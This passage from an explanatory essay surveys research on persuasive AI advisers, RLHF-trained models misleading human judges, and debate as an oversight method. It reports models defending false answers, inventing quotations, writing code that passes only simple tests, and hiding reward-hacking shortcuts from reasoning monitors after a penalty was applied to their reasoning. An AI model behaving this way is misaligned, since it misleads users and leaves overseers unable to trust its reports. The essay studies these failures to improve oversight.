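Here c is the student's confidence in their original answer, from 0 to 1. A student with no confidence is guessing and would switch half the time by chance, while a student who is certain would never switch. The final question was one the student felt least sure about. Average confidence on it was 21%, so the baseline was about 40%.

The model persuaded the student in 79% of these final conversations. The rate was 82% when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students' accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards. The model corrected most of the students who had been wrong, but it also misled most of those who had been right.

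These students did far worse than the judges in the New York consultancies, who had more time and could ask for genuine quotations from the story. Those judges also started with no firm opinion, whereas Jones and colleagues' adviser always contradicted the student. So whenever the adviser defended the truth, the student had already chosen the wrong answer.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. When the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, people chose its answer 88.6% of the time if that answer was right and 45.7% of the time if it was wrong. For human persuaders, whom the researchers paid for success, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%.

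These gaps are large, but they partly reflect people who would have answered correctly anyway. If people working alone would have got about 71% of the questions right, Claude's arguments raised agreement by 17 percentage points whether it defended the right answer or the wrong one. Jones and colleagues tested only disagreements, which removed the advantage that correct answers have before anyone argues for them. Their result is a better guide to whether true arguments are more persuasive than false ones, while Liu and colleagues' figures are closer to how often people end up accepting right and wrong answers.

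### What feedback adds to an explanation

The students in the first experiment did learn something about their adviser. It won the final conversation 95% of the time when it had been right in all four earlier ones, compared with 61% when it had always been wrong. But 61% is still well above the chance baseline. Students who had seen the adviser fail every time would have done better to treat its disagreement as a reason to keep their answer.

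Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 students who weren't told the correct answers. In a third experiment, they randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. This time, the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was about 3%.

| Success in the final conversation | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
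|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confidently correct students, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confidently correct students, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students were about as likely to believe an adviser that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. The difference between the two rates, 38% and 48%, was not statistically significant.

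Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that stated an answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Hints changed 17% of final answers and conversations changed 42%, so the model's arguments made its answers much more persuasive. But feedback affected hints and conversations in much the same way. With feedback, hints from a source that had always been right succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 6% for a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%. The students had apparently learned how often the source was right, which they could do without understanding the arguments.

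Feedback from a source other than the explainer shows the judge how often the explainer makes a convincing case for something false. An explanation can't provide this information, because the explainer chooses what goes into it.

A judge who knows an adviser's record still can't tell from it whether the latest claim is true. In the third experiment, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 38% of students to give up a correct answer when they had received no feedback on its record, and 67% when feedback had confirmed that record. The feedback gave students good reason to trust the adviser, so the adviser misled more of them. The chess adviser who planned a late betrayal was also relying on trust earned through earlier good advice.

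Students without feedback could sometimes tell that a claim was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting its false claims didn't make them more suspicious of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

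Even with feedback, people had trouble working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, students whose adviser had always been wrong thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. These cases call for different responses, because an adviser that makes mistakes may still be useful on easier questions, but one that is trying to mislead will be most careful to sound right when it is wrong.

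Jones and colleagues give several reasons why people often lack feedback outside experiments. People usually ask AI systems about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The outcome of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear and depends on many things besides the advice. Questions about history or personal relationships may never get a definite answer. The saver has the first two problems, so even if her fund does well, she won't know whether the advice was good or she was lucky.

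### When the truth had an advantage

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 people online and had some of them act as advisers. The human advisers had no special expertise and often had to argue against their own answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and their final question was one they had been very confident about, rightly or wrongly.

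| Final conversation | Success with true answer | Success with false answer | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, unsure students | 76% | 82% | −0.21 |
| GPT-5, confident participants | 78% | 63% | 0.44 |
| Human adviser, confident participants | 65% | 33% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers, but people made better decisions with the humans. Based on the rates in the table, accuracy rose from 50% to about 58% with GPT-5 and about 66% with a human. The truth advantage was significant for humans and not quite significant for GPT-5 (p = 0.06), but the difference between the two was not significant.

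The humans did worst when they defended a false answer that they believed to be false. In final conversations where they argued against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if their assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. They may have found it hard to lie, or hard to think of good arguments for something they didn't believe. Either way, this supports Christiano's worry that human experts may be too easy a test.

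Across all four experiments, the truth advantage depended on how sure people were beforehand. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its earlier record didn't indicate whether it was right. They estimated a truth advantage of about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and about 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of that difference came from people who had started with the right answer, who were harder to mislead when they were more confident.

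Confidence is a weak safeguard in practice. The participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The saver is more like the students who were unsure. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

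Some false answers were also harder to defend than others. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day ten. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day five, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. A participant only had to ask what would happen the day after the jar was half full. By contrast, the model was less successful at persuading people that 0.999... (with the nines repeating forever) equals 1, which is true, than at persuading them that it doesn't.

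A judge can't rely on a persuasive AI system to abandon a false position. The AI advisers gave up in 8% of the conversations in which they were assigned to defend something false, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. When the researchers left out the conversations in which the model gave up, the pooled truth advantage shrank from ten points to eight and just missed statistical significance. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave up most often.

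### How far a model told to lie resembles one trained to persuade

GPT-4.5, when assigned an answer to defend, and a system trained on what convinces people both aim for agreement whether or not the answer is true, and both may know the right answer. GPT-4.5 showed how little the judge may be able to learn from such an adviser, even though its developers had not trained it for this task and the researchers did not select its best arguments. A system with that training could be more dangerous. If it could also choose which answer to defend, it would avoid ones like the false sourdough answer.

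Telling a model to lie also leads it to deceive mainly through false statements. The AI advisers made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer. The AI and human advisers almost never misled people through true statements alone. The consultants in New York, whose judges could ask for genuine quotations, relied much more on leaving things out. If a developer penalised false statements, training a system to persuade could also teach it to mislead by omission.

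The danger of persuasive AI may depend heavily on whether it is allowed to lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), several models were allowed to lie while arguing for or against conspiracy theories. Arguments against the theories did not consistently shift average belief more than arguments for them, and people who heard the case for a theory rated the AI as more informative than did those who heard the case against it. But arguments against the theories produced more large changes of mind, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments in favour.

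Jones and colleagues' experiments may exaggerate the danger in other ways. They didn't pay participants for correct answers, and most conversations were very short. Their adviser was also wrong much more often than a product people would keep using. On the other hand, a judge who knows her adviser is usually right has less reason to examine the case where it is wrong.

The largest difference is the source of the deception. Jones and colleagues knew which answers were false because they had assigned them, and they could have stopped the lying by changing the prompt. A developer who trains a model to win approval may never ask it to deceive, and so may not know which of its explanations are misleading.

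## Models trained for human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models trained to win human approval would mislead people without being told to. They had people judge the models' work before and after the training.

They distinguish three rewards. The true reward, $R^*$, depends only on whether an output is correct. The human reward, $R^{human}$, is the rating a person gives in limited time. The training reward, $R^{train}$, is a program's estimate of that rating, which developers use because people can't rate outputs fast enough for training. For the saver, $R^*$ would depend on whether the plan leaves her better off, $R^{human}$ would be whether she says yes after one evening, and $R^{train}$ would be a program's guess at whether someone like her would say yes.

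Training raises $R^{train}$, and a model can often achieve this in ways any reader would notice. Wen and colleagues mention a summarisation model that learned to score well on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries. Misleading people is harder, because the model has to find something that works on both the imitation and people it did not encounter in training.

### The tasks and the judges

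In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Judges could see the passage and the argument but had only three minutes to decide. Judges in the New York consultancies had enough time to read the story but weren't shown it.

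Wen and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is very small by current standards. They first trained it to imitate answers and arguments from the New York experiment, then trained two versions for approval. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The other used a general reward model, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and compare two models' replies.

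In the second task, a different 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote short programs to solve difficult puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its puzzle, and puzzles had an average of 34 tests. Judges had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The program came without an explanation, so this task is closer to judging an action directly.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked them. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. This crude reward correlated with a judge's verdict (0.59) almost as strongly as a second judge's verdict did (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

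Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to the questions, and 10 engineering and computing students judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired 20 more people but dropped them after a practice round, some for agreeing with whatever the model wrote. The researchers paid judges $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong verdict, and between $1 and $9 for a verdict on a program. Judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after approval training.

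### What approval training changed

The training barely improved correctness in any of the three versions, but approval rose in all of them:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
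| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

False acceptance rose by about 24 points on questions, with either reward model, and by about 18 points on programs. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions or puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The table also allows a rough estimate of where the extra approvals went. Approving a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right one raises approval and lowers the error rate. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, then

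$$\Delta(\text{wrong and approved}) = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error}}{2}$$

With the general reward model, wrong answers accounted for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. For programs, they accounted for practically all of the rise. With the task-specific reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5. The judges had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas DeepSeek-R1 in the electricity experiment had simply become more likely to approve answers.

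An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing, perhaps partly because Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, so judges who were unsure about a correct answer were marked wrong.

The judges put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote a few more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges made more errors after the training, depending on the version, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evidence for programs, with only ten judges, was barely significant (p = 0.049).

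### Why wrong outputs became more convincing

The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model's argument for the wrong answer was a vague paragraph about publishers saving money. After training, its argument included what looked like two quotations from the passage, with precise figures for the benefit to national economies. The judge accepted the wrong answer and cited these figures. Invented quotations would have failed in the New York experiment, where software marked the genuine ones.

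The trained model also quoted real fragments that seemed to support a wrong answer, and these could fool even judges who checked them against the passage. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed that its argument was flawed. After training, such contradictions became less common, and the remaining errors were subtler, such as a false claim about cause and effect. Judges who look for contradictions will therefore find fewer of them, even when the conclusion is wrong.

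The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs from the trained model contained fewer of the small, named functions that help a reader follow the logic, so judges relied more on their own tests. But the model had been trained to pass simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find. Training also removed some of the obvious errors that judges looked for first, such as code that would crash on unusual inputs.

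Wen and colleagues also trained models on $R^*$ and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions or puzzles from the main experiment. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had when models were trained on the imitation of human ratings. But approval hardly rose either. On the questions, the explanations may have held it back. This training rewarded only the answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and judges often chose "I'm not sure".

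The researchers then tried to detect wrong programs without relying on judges, using a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. An earlier probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. One possible reason is that this model had learned what passes simple tests without representing its programs as wrong, so there was no internal sign of deception to find.

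### What the models could read

The most serious criticism of this experiment is that the question-answering model often had no way to find the right answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and reran part of the training.

Neither reward model was given the passage when it scored an answer. Each received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer with its argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no way to check whether it was right. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this. A table in the paper's appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without a passage, but few readers would have understood from it how little that model could check.

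The model in training was hardly better informed, because the code cut the passage off so early that GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to settle the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In the critics' reruns, the trained model ended up choosing a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model had little room to raise its reward by choosing better answers, but it could still do so by improving its arguments.

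Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text either, so a reward model without the passage imitates a realistic judge. They also pointed out that training software commonly cuts off long texts. They added that they had neither shown the model examples of deception nor rewarded it for deceiving people. The critics consider the missing text a bug that developers would try to avoid.

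Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole passage to both the model and the general reward model. To handle the longer text, they used a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and they also had it write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. So with the same kind of reward, a model that could find the right answer learned to find it more often.

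When they removed most of the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Unlike in their rerun of the original set-up, it didn't fall as the reward rose. The original pattern may therefore depend on the older model or how it was prompted, as well as on the missing text. They lacked the computing power to test these separately, and they didn't rerun the version with the task-specific reward model.

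The repaired experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing, though they may have. Suppose the share of wrong answers that judges accepted had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Out of every 100 answers, judges would have accepted about 24 wrong ones before training and about 20 afterwards. They would be misled less often overall, but would be much more likely to believe a wrong answer when they received one.

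The criticism is weaker for the programs. The code cut off the puzzle description in only about a third of cases, and the critics did not repeat this part of the experiment. The code did limit the length of the programs, which might have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. The reward was also a simpler substitute for human approval than a developer would normally use.

Nobody disputes that the judges accepted more wrong outputs after the training, even though they had the passage that the reward model lacked. What the model learned from a poorly informed reward therefore also worked on better informed people. The disagreement is about how often ordinary training creates those conditions. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They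 doubt only that this experiment reveals much about training on feedback from people hired to rate outputs.

The missing passage is a less artificial flaw in the saver's case than in the case of a story, because nobody rating her system's advice that evening could see how the fund's borrowers will do over the next five years. If the system can't predict this either, training can still improve the two pages of explanation. A developer could give raters the contract and the fund's accounts, which would help the system learn to get those parts right, but raters still couldn't check some of what makes the plan good or bad.

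### Training on what changes people's minds

Hackenburg and colleagues trained models directly for persuasion. People in the UK talked with a model about a political issue for nine minutes on average and stated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of these opinions have no right answer, so the experiment can't measure discernment. But the researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

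To train for persuasion, researchers used real opinion changes from 56,283 conversations to teach a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, a method called best-of-N selection. On two Llama models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also made an 8-billion-parameter model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

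Selection helped commercial models much less, by about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because those models' replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This had no significant effect on persuasion and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. So training on persuasive examples doesn't always make a model less accurate.

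A simple instruction could affect accuracy more than the selection did. The most persuasive of eight instructions was to focus on facts and evidence. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

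Commercial training may have made GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate. The March 2025 version changed opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training because they believe the two versions are the same size. OpenAI has not published enough detail about that training to show what caused the difference, and nothing suggests that the company was trying to make the model politically persuasive.

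The researchers then estimated how the most persuasive combination of model, instruction, training and personal information would perform:

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Change of opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

That is about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average set-up and between six and seven in the most persuasive one. Someone who caught three of those six or seven would still miss more inaccurate claims than most people heard in the average set-up.

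The models persuaded people by making many claims, and the evidence suggests that lying did not help. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the set-ups, inaccurate claims did not seem to persuade people any better than accurate ones. The inaccuracies probably came from producing so many claims at once.

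This is still a problem for a judge, because people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. If they had discounted false claims, making more of them would have made a model less persuasive, and training for persuasion would have pushed it towards accuracy. Instead, the reward did nothing to discourage errors. Counting facts doesn't help a judge either, since the conversations with the most facts tended to be the least accurate.

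Being able to ask questions may not make a saver any safer. Conversations changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word written message did, depending on the model. At least some of that advantage could come from answering people's real doubts, which an honest adviser would also do.

### Penalising a model for what it admits

An accident at Google shows a related problem with training on a model's account of its own behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to check whether the model did the task properly. A model may instead take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

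Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that did not contribute to any model Google released. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

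A developer who read only the model's reasoning would have seen the problem appear to shrink by more than half while it was growing. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

A model's silence about shortcuts also became weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on one task in five and never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If it mentioned no shortcut, a developer could be about 97% sure there was none using the rates from the start of the run, but only about 92% sure using the rates from the end. The developer could not detect this change from the reasoning alone.

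In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small run. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Nobody tested human judges here, so we don't know how many more bad solutions a person would have accepted. The reasoning also wasn't written to convince a reader. But a developer could easily create the same pressure on explanations. Suppose the saver's system writes that it ranked the funds by return and ignored when she needs her money. A rater would rightly mark that advice down. The system could earn a better mark by taking the date into account, or by leaving out that it ignored it. If the rater sees only the explanation, both changes get the same reward, and deleting a sentence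 is usually easier than giving better advice.

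## One persuader compared with two opposed persuaders

Nobody reading the advice knew as much as the saver's system, so it could leave out that it had ignored her date. A second system, rewarded for finding faults in that advice, would have an incentive to bring the date up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a judge. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

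Judges in the New York experiment were right more often with two human explainers than with one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human explainers with language models and selected the models' arguments for persuasiveness.

### Language models arguing about a hidden story

As in New York, only the explainers could read the science fiction story, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. The explainers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, two in each debate and one in each consultancy. They argued over three rounds. A consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so judges had about the same amount to read in both formats.

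For each argument, the model wrote sixteen drafts, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story, picked the draft most likely to convince a judge.

In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgments on 47 questions and got no feedback on their answers. GPT-4-Turbo also acted as a judge.

| Help for the judge | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
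| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate helped both kinds of judge most, but people also did much better with one persuader than with none. When a consultant is right half the time,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{discernment}$$

so an accuracy of 78% means that people accepted right answers 56 points more often than wrong ones. The human consultants in New York left their judges with a gap of 48 points. Selecting the best of sixteen drafts clearly didn't stop people from telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4-Turbo's 54% implies a gap of only 8 points.

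The gain from 60% to 78% is approximate, because the unaided judges answered a different batch of questions. A language model chose the drafts, and people may find different things convincing. In a side experiment, Khan and colleagues showed people arguments from two weaker explainers. One was much better than the other at persuading model judges, but people's results with the two were very similar.

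Human judges chose wrongly in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Gullibility, where the judge went along without any plausible evidence, contributed to only 14% of the failed consultancies. The most common problem in failed debates was that the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations, which happened in 67% of them.

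In some debates the judge could question the debaters, and in others the judge only read a finished transcript. Accuracy was the same either way. Judges had some idea of when they were likely to be right. They were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their judgments on finished debates, and 94% of those confident judgments were correct.

### Measuring persuasiveness without the right answers

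Developers often don't know which answers are right, so Khan and colleagues measured a debater's skill by what the judge accepted. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. The researchers then converted win rates into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A debater rated $E_1$ should beat one rated $E_2$ with probability

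$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

GPT-4-Turbo, writing sixteen drafts per argument, was rated 141 points above a version of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 that wrote only one, so it should win about 69% of their debates.

None of this requires the right answers. The researchers used those afterwards, to give each debater one rating for arguing the right answer, $E^C$, and another for arguing the wrong one, $E^I$. If two copies of the same model debate, neither is more skilled, so only the difference between these ratings should matter:

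$$\text{judge's accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}$$

A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 200 points gives 76%. This is the truth advantage expressed in rating points.

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge to rate 20 debaters built from four language models. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when arguing for the correct answer. When copies of each debater argued with each other about new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. The result was the opposite for consultants, which argue unopposed. As the number of drafts grew, the case for wrong answers improved more than the case for right ones, and the judge became less accurate.

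This may be partly because the models already argued well for right answers after their commercial training, so selection had more room to improve arguments for wrong ones. Something similar happened in the earlier example of choosing among many drafts, where the acceptance rate for bad actions caught up once the judge was accepting nearly every good one. In a debate, the judge compares two arguments, and better wording helps both. The debater with the right answer also benefits more from searching the story for evidence, since the story supports that answer. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and fewer invented ones.

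This result comes from model judges. People were also less accurate when weaker models debated, which fits the pattern, although those debates covered different questions. Stronger consultants persuaded people more often overall, but this doesn't show whether selecting from even more drafts would eventually remove the benefit people got from a single consultant.

### How much the quotations did

Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, removing either the quotations or the arguments around them. Without quotations, the judge was less accurate in both debates and consultancies, because explainers defending wrong answers could lie more easily. In this task, the checked quotations helped the judge most, and it was much more accurate when it read them without the persuasive arguments.

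Khan and colleagues didn't repeat this test with people. But 81% of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations, so much of the gain from one consultant, and from debate, probably depended on the tool that verified those quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and a judge who couldn't read the original would have no way to find out.

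The saver could have a similar tool for the fund's contract, but not for the soundness of its loans.

### Claims that people already have views about

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, a subject people already have opinions about, unlike an unfamiliar science fiction story. One claim was about whether homemade masks block particles less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged several claims before and after an exchange with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite sources and answer questions.

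Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. After a consultancy, it was 60.0%, compared with 61.4% before. The small change hides a large effect on what people believed, which shows up when the sessions are split by whether the consultant's claim was true:

| Consultant's position | Judge agreed beforehand | Judge agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

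The consultant raised agreement with its answer by 22 points when it was right and by about 24 when it was wrong. People agreed with right consultants more often than wrong ones only because they already favored the right answer before reading anything. With debate, the gap between how often people chose the right side and the wrong side grew from about 26 points to 40.

Consultancy also left people badly calibrated. Their average squared error was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Debate lowered the error to 0.231, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

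When the consultant in Rahman and colleagues' study argued against a judge's correct initial answer, 60% of mainstream judges changed their minds, compared with 39% of sceptical judges. Debate had an advantage over consultancy of about 15 points among mainstream judges, but under 5 points among sceptical judges, where the difference was not statistically significant.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten less familiar scientific and technological subjects. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept the false claim that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The judges were not experts, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with the wrong general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

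They analysed 507 human decisions across five experiments:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a different claim on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The gain from debate was significant (p = 0.028), but it is weaker evidence that debate improves judgment than it appears. People in that group started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. Their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, because the group had only about 92 people, judging from the percentages. Another group, which read debates before discussing them, provides some evidence that debate helps. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, although this increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

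The bottom row of the table shows people who read a debate about one claim and then judged another. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because this group's final accuracy was close to that of the people who judged the claim they had read about. But the group's accuracy wasn't significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction), and with so few people, finding no difference between the groups is weak evidence that they were alike. For now we have no good reason to think that a debate about the lending fund would help the saver judge the next fund she is offered.

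Debate didn't reliably help the model judges. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models' accuracy changed little. The judges often knew the facts already, so the arguments gave them less new information than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the story was hidden from the judges.

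### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

A consultant in these experiments has to defend a wrong answer half the time, and few people would keep using an adviser who was wrong that often. Debate may look good partly because researchers compare it with an unrealistically bad adviser. In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed a fairer comparison called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

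The choice makes a difference to the results. Suppose that Rahman and colleagues' consultant had been right in a share A of cases, and people had accepted its right and wrong claims as often as they did in the experiment. Their accuracy would be

$$0.84A + 0.37(1-A)$$

This accuracy exceeds the 70% people achieved with debate once A is above about 70%. If A is 85%, it would be 77%, and people who always followed the adviser would be right 85% of the time. A developer could fairly point out that such an adviser leads to more correct decisions on its own than two equally matched debaters do. But people judging its claims would accept 63% of the wrong ones, while with debate they chose the wrong side only 30% of the time.

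*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy. In open consultancy, one model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its own solution. Debate added a critic, which said whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. In both versions, a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the first model nor the critic had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

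Debate still improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the critic reduced the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't match debate on the programming problems, so the benefit didn't come only from reading more text. The unfair comparison can't explain all of debate's advantage, at least for model judges.

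The forced wrong answers also help address Christiano's question. An experimenter has to see what happens when a capable explainer argues for something bad, and a system that chose its answers honestly would seldom do that. The even split between right and wrong answers gives a poor estimate of how often people would be misled in ordinary use, but it is a reasonable way to test whether an explanation can protect them when the advice is wrong.

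### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Debate is well suited to tasks where the judge can't read the story, because one debater can quote what the other left out. If the judge can read everything, the debaters have to help with the reasoning instead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate and consultancy with a judge answering alone. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate offered little improvement over the judge alone when nothing was hidden, and could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

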